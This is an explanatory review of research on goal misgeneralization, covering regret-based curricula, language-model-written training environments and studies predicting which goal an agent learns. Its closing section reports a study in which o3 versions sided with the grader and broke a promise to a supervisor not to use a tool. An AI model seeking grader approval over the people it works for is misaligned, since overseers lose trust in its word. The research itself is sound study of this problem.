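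One fault in the objective itself arises when the agent can't see everything about its level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while a policy that knew the maze would get 1. Its regret is therefore 1, and training can't reduce it. In ordinary mazes the maximum reward is 0.9, so the agent's regret there is never above 0.9. An ideal level-chooser therefore always selects the two T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes.

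This breaks the first step in the proof of Theorem 2, because no policy has zero regret in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, which limits the shortfall to ε plus the unavoidable regret in the worst levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, that difference is 1 − 0 = 1. The return in a maze is never more than 0.9, so the limit is too loose to guarantee anything about the agent's performance.

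As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in stages. The agent first learns a minimax-regret policy as usual. The algorithm then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can come up in the levels selected so far, removes those levels, and repeats the game with the rest. Each stage leaves the regret in earlier levels unchanged and can lower, but not raise, the worst regret in the remaining levels.

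An approximate version, called ReMiDi, was tested in a game with 64 levers, where pulling the one correct lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling any other gives −1. In some levels the agent is told which lever is correct. In the rest it has to guess, and the rewards are ten times larger. Guessing gives an average return of about −9.7 when 10 is possible, so the regret is about 19.7, while regret in a level where the agent is told the answer can never exceed 2. Level replay with exact regret therefore trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when it was told the correct lever. The agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well at guessing and chose the correct lever every time it was told.

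Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to expose the problem, and note that it has seldom caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. It couldn't occur in the three grid worlds above, where the agent sees the whole maze. But an agent that uses websites or works with people often lacks information that would change the best action. A level-chooser for such an agent might mostly choose tasks where the agent can only guess, and too few that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

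### Choosing levels the agent sometimes solves

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined what two common estimates of regret measure. MaxMC is similar to max-latest but uses the network's predicted return in place of the average return. *Positive value loss* is high when the agent does better than it predicted. They trained an agent with level replay to steer a simulated robot, then collected 2,500 levels ranging from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate, whereas regret should fall. Positive value loss varied so much that it gave many mastered levels a high priority. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve.

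Sampling for Learnability replaces regret with *learnability*. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The method typically tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent for a while on an equal mix of these and new random levels before repeating the test. In four sets of tasks, agents trained this way did better on the levels they found hardest than agents trained with level replay. They also did better than agents trained with ACCEL wherever the two were compared.

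For an agent with a wrong goal, learnability has an obvious weakness. In a task where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and every level can be solved, regret is 1 − p:

| Chance of solving the level | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always runs to the corner never gets cheese placed elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere have the same learnability as levels it has mastered. If it gets the cheese by accident one time in twenty, these levels rank equally with mazes it solves nineteen times in twenty. Ranking by regret would put them at or near the top. Learnability could still help early on, while the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues thought using learnability might reduce goal misgeneralization if it led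 to more training in distinguishing levels, but noted in 2025 that nobody had studied this.

When Rutherford and colleagues gave an algorithm exact regret and only solvable levels, it matched their own method on the robot task, and they don't claim that regret is the wrong target in principle. This agrees with the results in keys and chests, where exact regret worked but estimated regret didn't. Their method applies only to tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks, they suggest using the variance of the agent's returns, but an agent that collects every key on every attempt would have a low variance.

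### A better estimate of regret

Mead and colleagues keep regret as the target and try to estimate it better. MaxMC needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely in the hardest levels, and positive value loss favours levels that went better than expected. Their estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, uses the network's predictions during an attempt. If V(s) is the return the agent can expect from situation s onwards, then in a deterministic game

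regret ≥ max over t of (rewards up to step t, discounted + γᵗV(sₜ)) − V(s₀)

The reasoning is that the best policy can do at least as well as the network predicts from the most promising point the agent reached. Suppose an agent walks up to a door, where the network predicts a return of 0.9, then walks away and finishes with a return of 0. It has missed a return of about 0.9, even if it has never done well in that level. The full method averages such comparisons over the whole attempt.

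They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the agent must fetch a key first. Few random mazes require the key, so those that do are a useful parallel to rare distinguishing levels. Level replay with the older estimates did extremely badly on test mazes that required the key. With the new estimate, it did better than every earlier method they tried, including ACCEL with the older estimates and Sampling for Learnability. In larger mazes, random generation seldom produced useful levels. A new generator that builds the maze as the agent explores did much better there than level replay or ACCEL, but training with it took about four times as long.

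How well the estimate handles a proxy goal would depend on what the network bases its predictions on. The critic in the CoinRun agent predicted high returns at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. A mouse with a similar critic would predict a high return as it approached the corner, then get nothing, so the estimated regret would be high in the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. This could be an advantage over max-latest. However, Mead and colleagues also set the score to zero in any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible ones. That rule would discard every distinguishing level in which the mouse had not yet run into the cheese by accident. This would be fairly simple to test, since the old estimate is already known to fail in the keys-and-chests game, where the exact one works.

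### Agents that stop learning from the levels they get

Well-chosen levels help only if the agent can still learn from them. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics puzzles. In the most complex puzzles, level replay kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and was not learning from. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, and its predictions of the agent's returns became less accurate.

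The team then limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learned to predict returns, but kept the same rule for choosing levels. Agents trained with level replay, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability all improved. In a longer run on the simplest puzzles, from two billion steps to five billion, the unmodified agent's returns fell while the modified agent's kept rising. These results come from one benchmark, and the team did not establish what change in the network causes the decline.

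A high share of distinguishing levels among those selected does not prove that training is correcting the agent's goal. An agent that learned early in training to run to the corner could keep receiving mazes with the cheese elsewhere, fail in them, and change very little, even though its coverage would look excellent in a plot of the selected levels.

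## Training environments written by language models

ACCEL can edit a maze only in ways that a programmer has allowed, whereas a language model can write a whole new environment, including its rules, as a computer program. *SPADE*, from August 2026, uses one model both to write environments and to train in them. Other recent projects have built collections of hundreds or thousands of environments. These environments rarely come with a short list of settings that a developer could vary and plot, so it is harder to find out what a collection lacks.

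### An environment as a program

Many of these programs share two functions. The first, usually called `reset`, sets up the starting state and returns the first observation. The second, `step`, takes the agent's action, updates the state, and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. *SPADE* illustrates the format with a short word-guessing game like Wordle. `reset` picks a secret word from a list of four and allows six guesses. `step` compares each guess with the secret word and marks every letter as correct, misplaced or absent. The same comparison acts as the checker. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every letter is right, and 0 if it runs out of guesses.

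Even this tiny game has gaps. Its four words are "spade", "trace", "lemon" and "graph". None has a repeated letter, and three have an A in the middle. The agent gets six guesses, enough to try all four words, so if it had memorized the list it could win every time without looking at the feedback. Anyone who read the code would notice this quickly, but a model can write thousands of environments, each with its own lists and rules.

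The environments for practising with software tools are longer. The state is a small database, such as a set of customer support tickets, and the agent reads or changes it by calling functions. A simulated user gives three to five instructions, one at a time. Each instruction has a condition that the database must meet before the next instruction arrives, and the agent gets a reward only if it completes every instruction.

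The model sometimes gets these conditions wrong. In one environment from near the end of a training run, the user first asks for all the high-priority tickets that are still new. The condition is that the database contains exactly two such tickets. Searching doesn't change any tickets, so the condition is presumably true from the start, and calling any function would count as following the instruction. The model's prompt had included a warning about this mistake. In another environment, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the condition checks only that the agent paid the invoice. *SPADE* acknowledges that its validation doesn't catch missing details like this.

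These are faults in the reward, so they aren't strictly goal misgeneralization. But developers see a similar symptom, because an agent that always pays from the wrong account looks perfect in training. Adding more environments with the same fault would not correct this behavior.

### Gaps from prompts and habits

When a language model writes the environments, the prompt is the closest thing to a list of settings, and changing it can have large and unexpected effects. In *AGENTMERCURY*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) trained a model to write simulated companies from short business descriptions. Each company has several software services, such as email and a customer database, and rules that link them. The trained model wrote a valid company for 25 of 30 new descriptions, but for only 3 when Jeong and Yoon added guidance and a worked example to the prompt. The same additions had helped the model before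 its training.

A prompt can also build one pattern into many environments. *SPADE* uses several variants of its prompt for software tasks. One variant requires exactly one instruction that the available tools can't satisfy, such as a question about tomorrow's weather in a shop's order system. It also requires a function called `decline_request`, which the agent should call in response to that instruction. This function doesn't appear in the other variants.

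If the model follows these prompts closely, each environment will include `decline_request` exactly when it contains an impossible request. The agent could then learn to decline whatever the tools can't do, which is the intended goal, or it could learn to look for something to decline whenever it sees `decline_request`. Separate counts of impossible requests and `decline_request` functions would both look adequate, because the environments lack only certain combinations of the two, as in the keys-and-chests game.

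Some patterns come from the model's tendencies. Jeong and Yoon asked GPT-5.4 to write companies for the same 30 descriptions. In 10 of them, it put both halves of a rule meant to link two services inside one service. Such a company can look normal, but it gives an agent no practice at keeping two systems consistent. They found the error because they had written a check for it. A pattern that nobody has thought to check for could recur throughout a collection.

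### One model as designer and agent

In each round of training, the model in *SPADE* writes a set of 24 environments. It then reads the code of each one and writes a hint of a few sentences, which should give the key insight and the expected format of the answer but not the answer itself. Acting as the agent, the model plays each environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it. The estimate of regret is

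average return with the hint − average return without it

In one game, the agent always failed without the hint and always succeeded with it, so the estimate was 1. In another, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, which gives 0.35. A difference near zero can mean that the agent has already mastered the environment, or that even the hint doesn't help.

The agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist, which could share the agent's proxy goal and so miss the mistake. A hint might avoid this, because the language model has read the code that calculates the reward. If a mouse always ran to the corner, a hint that the cheese could be anywhere might send it to the cheese. The estimated regret would then be high even if the mouse had never reached the cheese by accident, whereas the max-latest estimate requires that it has. But a hint about getting around walls would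 only help the mouse reach the corner faster, and the estimate would stay near zero. No hint can expose a mistake in the reward, since both averages are calculated from that reward.

Regret also makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty. The designer gets full marks for difficulty if the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint, falling to nothing at 25 percentage points outside that range. For regret, a difference of 0.15 is already enough for full marks. Three invented environments show how this works out:

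| Environment | Wins without hint | Wins with hint | Difficulty part | Regret part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always pursues a wrong goal, and the hint corrects it | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The agent wins half the time, and the hint is useless | 50% | 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The agent wins half the time, and the hint solves the problem | 50% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

An environment that perfectly exposes a wrong goal therefore gives the designer a lower reward than one with a useless hint. Learnability, which favours levels an agent solves half the time, has the same weakness. One part of the system counteracts this by keeping a memory of up to 200 earlier environments and giving the designer those with high regret as starting points for new ones.

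The team proves that, under idealized assumptions, an agent at equilibrium plays optimally without hints in every valid environment. This result resembles the guarantee for minimax regret, and the practical system falls short of it for similar reasons. Still, the model's average score on eight tests of maths, science, coding and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Replacing the regret-based reward with one based on how far the agent's success in an environment departed from its recent average gave a score of 55.9.

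### Diversity with and without source documents

Each time the designer writes a game, it also gets a document from a collection of 15,000 on maths and science. The collection came partly from the web and includes some documents on other subjects. For example, the designer turned a post about a car loan shared with a grandfather into a game about a family dispute over who owns the car.

To measure the effect of the documents, the team computed the Vendi score, the effective number of different items in a sample, for samples of 100 environments. They judged similarity with a model that compares texts, and divided the score by 100. Here are the results beside the average benchmark score from the best point in each run:

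| How the model wrote its environments | Vendi score ÷ sample size | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.68 | 58.3 |
| Without the memory | 0.69 | 53.2 |
| Without the memory or any training of the designer | 0.70 | 40.5 |
| Without source documents | 0.04 | 53.5 |

Without documents, 100 environments were about as varied as four completely different ones. Between steps 290 and 312 of that run, the model wrote 41 environments, all of them the same rotating-maze game with different layouts and small rule changes. A fixed pool of environments from before training scored 0.12, but *SPADE* leaves it out of the comparison because a different procedure produced it.

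The documents clearly prevented this collapse. The table gives much less reason to use diversity to predict what training will achieve. The run with the highest diversity had the worst result, almost 10 points below the untrained model. The run with hardly any diversity beat the untrained model by more than 3 points, although its best result came early, when its environments were most varied. The differences between the diversity scores of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70 probably mean nothing. When the team repeated the measurement with a method based on word use, the same three runs scored 0.53, 0.58 and 0.48, while the run without documents scored 0.05.

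Neither method would likely detect the pattern with `decline_request`, because environments about banking, phone contracts and hotel bookings have very different texts, even if the same shortcut works in all of them.

A narrower count can be more useful. The team checked how many of the physics games print the relevant formula in the opening text. Over 473 games, the share fell from 25% to 5%, although the instructions to the designer stayed the same. A developer who suspected that an agent might learn to use whatever formula is on the screen would want a number close to this one, but would also need to know how often the printed formula is the wrong one.

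### Writing a generator instead

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, instead used coding agents to help write generators, which then produce environments without further use of a language model. For a task about repairing a shop's sales data, the generator first creates a complete and correct set of records, then damages a copy in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and removing others. The agent in the environment has to repair the copy, and the undamaged records serve as the answer key.

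A seed number and a choice of size determine each environment. Developers therefore regain much of what they lose when a model writes every environment separately. They can read the generator's code to see what it varies, and they can sample from it with little computation. Hu and colleagues report a median of 30 seconds of processor time per environment. At that rate, 10,000 samples would take about 83 hours on one processor, or about 3.5 hours on 24. The coding agent's habits can still affect what the generator varies, but developers can look for them in the code.

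The collection has 1,170 environments in seven fields, including data engineering and computer security. Each one must pass eight automatic checks to be included. In one check, 14 attempts to game the grader must all score zero. Hidden tests also make changes that don't affect the meaning, to confirm that the grade stays the same. All of this tests the grader. Researchers could test an agent in the same way, by changing something irrelevant to the task and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

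Hu and colleagues label every environment on 19 axes, such as the kind of damage, the role of each file and the tools the agent needs. They argue that the most important axes for training are those that change what the agent has to repair and how. These labels are more informative than a count of environments, but a collection can cover every value on every axis and still have a serious gap.

Suppose that duplicate records appear only in spreadsheets and missing records only in databases across a set of training environments. Both kinds of damage and both kinds of file are present, but an agent could still learn to delete repeated rows whenever it opens a spreadsheet, without checking what is wrong. This fault, where every value occurs but only in a few fixed combinations, could be called *template locking*. A language model could plausibly produce it by reusing one familiar scenario of how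 spreadsheets go wrong.

Pairwise coverage, the share of possible pairs of values that appear in the collection, would detect this. Nineteen axes make 171 pairs. If every axis had five values, there would be 4,275 pairs of values, and each environment would contain 171 of them. A collection of 1,170 environments could easily include every pair, and a developer could ask the generators for any that were missing. But adding one example of each missing pair may not affect what the agent learns, so the share of environments in which the shortcut fails still matters.

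### From the collection to the training run

An agent may train on only a small part of a collection. Jeong and Yoon had 43,300 tasks set in 4,326 simulated companies, and counted how many of them contributed to the training of their smaller model:

| | In the collection | Used in training | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43,300 | 3,200 | 7.4% |
| Companies | 4,326 | 2,313 | 53.5% |
| Combinations of services | 148 | 93 | 62.8% |
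| Tools | 842 | 638 | 75.8% |

They take this as evidence that a small share of the tasks can preserve much of the collection's variety. It can, but a random sample of the same size would cover about as many companies. Each company has ten tasks, so if training uses a random 7.4% of all tasks, the chance that it misses all ten from a given company is 0.926¹⁰, or about 46%. Random selection should therefore reach about 54% of the companies.

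By the same arithmetic, a situation found in only one company has almost an even chance of never affecting the model. If one task in 1,000 distinguished the intended goal from a proxy, the whole collection would contain about 43 such tasks, and training would use about three. A developer who measured coverage on the whole collection could easily miss how few of them training used.

A model can also train on a task and learn nothing from it. Many language-model agents learn by group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, none beats the average and the model doesn't change. Hu and colleagues calculate how often this happens on hard tasks that reward only complete success. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts,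 they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%.

They were concerned with tasks that are too difficult, but the formula also applies to a model that has firmly learned the wrong goal. Suppose such a model does what its designers intended in only 1% of its attempts at distinguishing tasks. About 92 out of 100 of these tasks would have no effect on it, however good the coverage looked.

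Hu and colleagues give failed attempts partial credit for correct intermediate results. Attempts that fail at different stages then get different rewards, so the model can learn from them. This would help against a wrong goal only if the credit reflected the difference between that goal and the intended one. Two attempts that both deleted the wrong records might get the same partial credit, and the reward would then not steer the model toward different behavior.

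### Expressive range analysis without a list of settings

Boucher, Smith and Telliel propose extending expressive range analysis to generative AI, but choosing the prompts and metrics is difficult. A language model can respond to any text, so its range depends on the prompts someone chooses.

The choice of prompts is less of a problem for training environments, because a developer wants to know what one particular pipeline makes and can sample with the prompts and documents it actually uses. Jeong and Yoon's experiment with the added example is a good reason not to substitute a simplified prompt. In a system like *SPADE*, however, the designer changes during training. A plot from before training would have shown formulas in about a quarter of the physics games, and the plot would have been badly out of date by the end. The developer would have to repeat the analysis at intervals.

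Choosing metrics is harder. Every CoinRun level has a coin whose position is easy to plot, but a game about heating a gas and a game about a disputed car have no such object in common. One option is to use very general measurements. *SPADE* reports that its games stayed at about 320 lines of code, 13 hidden variables and 8 to 10 turns throughout training, while the number of different reward levels in a game rose from 3.7 to 5.8. Like the linearity of a platform level, these figures describe the games but have little to do with proxy goals.

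These figures are also averages, and expressive range analysis exists partly because averages hide variation. In the companies that Jeong and Yoon generated, the average number of tools is 16.1, but a histogram shows that the number is always 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26. Every company has the same ten basic tools, and each additional kind of record adds four more, for searching, listing, fetching and updating those records. An agent trained there might come to expect that it can update anything it can search for, whereas real business software often has records that a user can read but not change.

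A developer could also measure what all the environments share because of their format. In the software tasks from *SPADE*, every environment has a list of functions, a sequence of instructions and a worked solution. A program could check thousands of them and record how often the first instruction is a search, how often an instruction gives the exact record number, and where the correct function comes in the list. Any value close to 0% or 100% would suggest a possible proxy. The developer could then write a script that follows the proxy and count how often it passes, as in the check on Airbnb listings described earlier.

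Environment builders already measure some aspects of coverage by reporting totals, labeling environments and mapping them by similarity. They don't usually plot specific features against each other across the whole collection, although this step is the most likely to reveal two features that always occur together.

### Similar texts and different abilities

Jeong and Yoon's analysis shows that text similarity can describe a set of tasks poorly. They mapped the task descriptions by the words they contain and found clear clusters, but the clusters didn't correspond to the business area, the user's role or the number of tools. Tasks involving customer records, billing, project management and support formed separate groups when they were mapped by the tools available. About 8% of tasks also had a near-duplicate in the collection, with a text similarity above 0.99. Only 17% of these pairs came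 from the same company, so most of the repetition came from templates shared between companies.

Zhu and colleagues make a broader criticism. They argue that descriptions and code are surface features, which needn't reflect what an agent has to learn. Their alternative, choosing environments by the abilities that agents use in them, produced the 40.3% gain reported earlier. The scores behind that average show more clearly what happened. All of them come from the same 30 test environments:

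| Training environments | Success on single-step tasks | Score on multi-step tasks | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | |
| 30 chosen at random, balanced by category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2% |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.5% |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3% |

The random selection helped with single-step tasks but made the model worse at multi-step ones. With the same total amount of training, thirty well-chosen environments produced better results on both kinds of task than all 170 did. The absolute gains are modest, at 7.2 and 2.7 points, because the model started from low scores.

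Zhu and colleagues chose environments to cover 72 core abilities. Their method also has to check whether training on two environments would pull the model's weights in opposite directions, which requires the model as well as the environments.

In another experiment, they built each environment in a set twice, once with text observations and once with images, and kept everything else the same. Training one model on the whole set, instead of a separate model on each environment, lowered the average score by 1.3% with text and 10.7% with images. An analysis of the rules would have found no difference between the two versions. Similarly, changing the number of copies of the dish's position changed the mouse's goal even though the mazes stayed the same.

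An ability profile is therefore a better guide to competence than a comparison of texts, at least in this collection. It is still a weak warning about wrong goals, as described earlier, because an agent that searches for a ticket, reads it and updates it uses the same three abilities whether or not it has picked the right ticket.

### Benchmark scores and goals

None of these four projects appears to have tested which goal its agents learned. They measured task success, mostly on benchmarks that other groups had designed. After training, Jeong and Yoon's smaller model improved from 12.3 to 15.7 on a set of business tasks, but its score on the customer service part fell from 9.2 to 5.6. That drop could be partly noise, since scores varied by about 2 points between runs. Even if the drop was real, the score doesn't show whether the model became less able to do these tasks or competently did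 something else.

A higher benchmark score doesn't rule out a proxy goal if the benchmark shares the regularities of the training environments. Hu and colleagues designed their collection for the computing and maths part of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They checked for copied text and found that no training environment shared a run of eight words with any test task. But a shared regularity, such as the newest file always being the correct one, needn't involve shared wording. The larger gain came on tasks they hadn't targeted. On part of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line tasks, success rose from 4% to 10%. This is good evidence that the model became more capable, but those tasks may not distinguish a model pursuing the intended goal from one pursuing a proxy.

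A developer could test the pattern with `decline_request` directly and with little effort by writing 50 tasks that contain an impossible request but don't provide the function, and 50 that provide the function but contain only possible requests. An agent with the intended goal would report the impossible requests in the first set and complete every task in the second. An agent that had learned to rely on the function might invent an answer when the function was missing, or decline a possible request because the function was there.

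## Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Counting the levels that distinguish two goals can show that training never separated them, but not which one an agent will adopt, because that also depends on the network, the order of training and chance. To find out what determines the goal, researchers have trained hundreds of small agents that differ in only one or two respects and compared what they then pursued.

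### A yellow gem or a red line

In the colour experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line reliably chose a yellow gem over a red line. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the two shapes the other way round.)

For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the original code and noticed a bias in the choice between the line and the gem. The program shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might therefore have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

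They built a simpler maze that removed this difference, which also cut a training run from 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random numbers that set the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each one on 1,000 new levels.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. A preference for yellow alone can't explain this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that each colour channel reaches the network as a separate grid of numbers, and that yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid and get the same reward. An agent that relies on the red grid will find a green line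 hard to see, so the yellow gem stands out, while one that relies on the green grid sees both objects as bright and can go to the line.

The choice of grid explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. In a regression across agents, the preference for green lines over red ones accounted for only 56% of the variation in the preference for yellow gems over red lines. It would have accounted for almost all of the variation if the choice of grid were the only factor. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

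One rare exception appeared among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. It was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such an agent turns up once in 512 runs, a developer who repeated training ten times would have about a 2% chance of seeing one.

A designer who recorded only the colour and shape of the goal would miss the feature these agents used. It would help to compute metrics from the shrunken images the network receives, one colour channel at a time. In the original maze, such metrics would have shown a visible line in about half of the images, even though every level contained one.

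### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* looks for regularities across many different training histories. Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, coloured black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. Including the originals, that made 108 agents. They trained another 190, most of them with a *distractor*, a second object that earned nothing, for a total of 298.

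Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. This gave 276 pairs, and each agent attempted 100 mazes per pair.

Training had never taught the agents how to choose between two such objects, so their choices could have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

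1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means a probability of about 76%. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the object the agent favoured 89.7% of the time.

The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent. But each prediction relies on the same agent's choices in about 200 other pairs, so this figure does not measure how well preferences can be predicted from training.

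Some features carried over to new objects much more than others, and shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only slightly preferred diamonds. The two agents learned different proxies even though the share of distinguishing levels was zero for both, since neither agent's training mazes separated colour from shape.

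After a second stage of training, agents also still valued the features of their first goal, even those that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it even more and learned less about the new features. For example, an agent that had learned to reach red crosses and then trained on black crosses would tend to value crosses highly and black hardly at all. A developer who plotted only the levels from the second stage would therefore miss training that still affects what the agent values. Brown and Young studied sequences of training stages because language models usually go through several.

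### Simulating a training history

Their method for predicting an agent's preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The object's own colour and shape get a 1 and everything else gets a 0.
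2. Represent the agent by ten numbers, w, which all start at the same value. The agent's value for an object is v = φ · Sw. The table S sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
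4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the probability of reaching the goal. An extra term, weighted by a number τ, keeps this probability from climbing all the way to 1.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Use the final w to predict the agent's choice for every pair.

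The table S, τ and the starting value of w contain 57 numbers in total, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young adjusted these numbers to reduce the difference between the predictions and the agents' real choices.

When there is no distractor, the simulated training settles once the value of the goal reaches 1/τ. The value of any other object is then

its starting value + (1/τ − the goal's starting value) × similarity(object, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

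where the similarities come from multiplying S by its own transpose. The fitted τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.43. Putting the fitted numbers into this formula gives these predictions for two agents, each choosing between an object with the right shape and one with the right colour:

| Training goal | Objects in the test | Goes to the right shape | Goes to the right colour | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
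| Red cross | Blue cross, red plus | 56.6% | 11.5% | 31.9% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, red plus | 23.0% | 47.7% | 29.3% |

The simulation follows shape in the first case and colour in the second, as the real agents did. The second prediction, however, is sensitive to the choice of shape. If a red ring replaces the red plus, the blue diamond scores slightly higher, because of an effect few designers would have guessed: in the fitted table, training on diamonds lowers the value of rings.

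### Accuracy on new training histories

A useful forecast has to work for agents that played no part in fitting the 57 numbers. Brown and Young measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Agents used for fitting | Agents to predict | Error | Error from guessing all outcomes equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same agents | 0.151 | 0.368 |
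| Three quarters | The other quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| Trained in one stage | Trained in two stages | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| Trained without a distractor | Trained with one | 0.154 | 0.366 |

The simulation's error is barely higher for held-out agents. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices, with one value per feature, have an error of 0.125. The simulation achieves almost nine tenths of that improvement over guessing without using any observations of the agent. On the agents used for fitting, it correctly identified the favoured object 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded attempts that reached neither object. They report neither percentage for the held-out agents.

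An agent's training history clearly matters for predicting its goal. On the two-stage agents, a version that considered only the latest stage of training had an error of 0.264, while a version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.202. Knowing what an agent has trained on therefore seems to help more than knowing the order.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to coverage. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross. A detour to the distractor reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, so the maze penalizes "go to crosses" as a proxy. The simulation predicted the effect of distractors from agents that had never encountered one, which is the kind of forecast a developer would want when deciding which levels to add. But when a distractor was used, it was present throughout the training stage. The experiment doesn't show what would happen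 if distractors appeared in only 1% or 10% of mazes, and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments that share determined whether the agent learned the right goal.

The method also depends on someone listing the right features. Colour and shape worked well here, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents show that a network may use something else. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network, so some of the remaining error could be chance variation that no method could predict. And a developer with a new kind of environment would have to train a set of agents to fit the 57 numbers, which is practical for small mazes but not for large language models.

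### Seeking the grader's approval

For language models, researchers have focused on one wrong goal, reward-seeking, that could arise in almost any environment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so better coverage doesn't rule out reward-seeking, as in the earlier example of the engineer who labels code.

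One test changes what the model believes about the grader. Researchers write thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbook passages that imply, for instance, that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership insists on honesty. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped. They use documents because the model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or suspect a test, although a prompt would be simpler.

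The documents have to set the grader against someone else. In early trials with only one party, models tended to assume that others wanted the same thing. A model that then did what the grader liked might have been trying to please its users. With opposed preferences, the measure for a behaviour *f* is

rate of *f* when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate of *f* when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

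Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can finish the job only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
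|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar trend with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the others.

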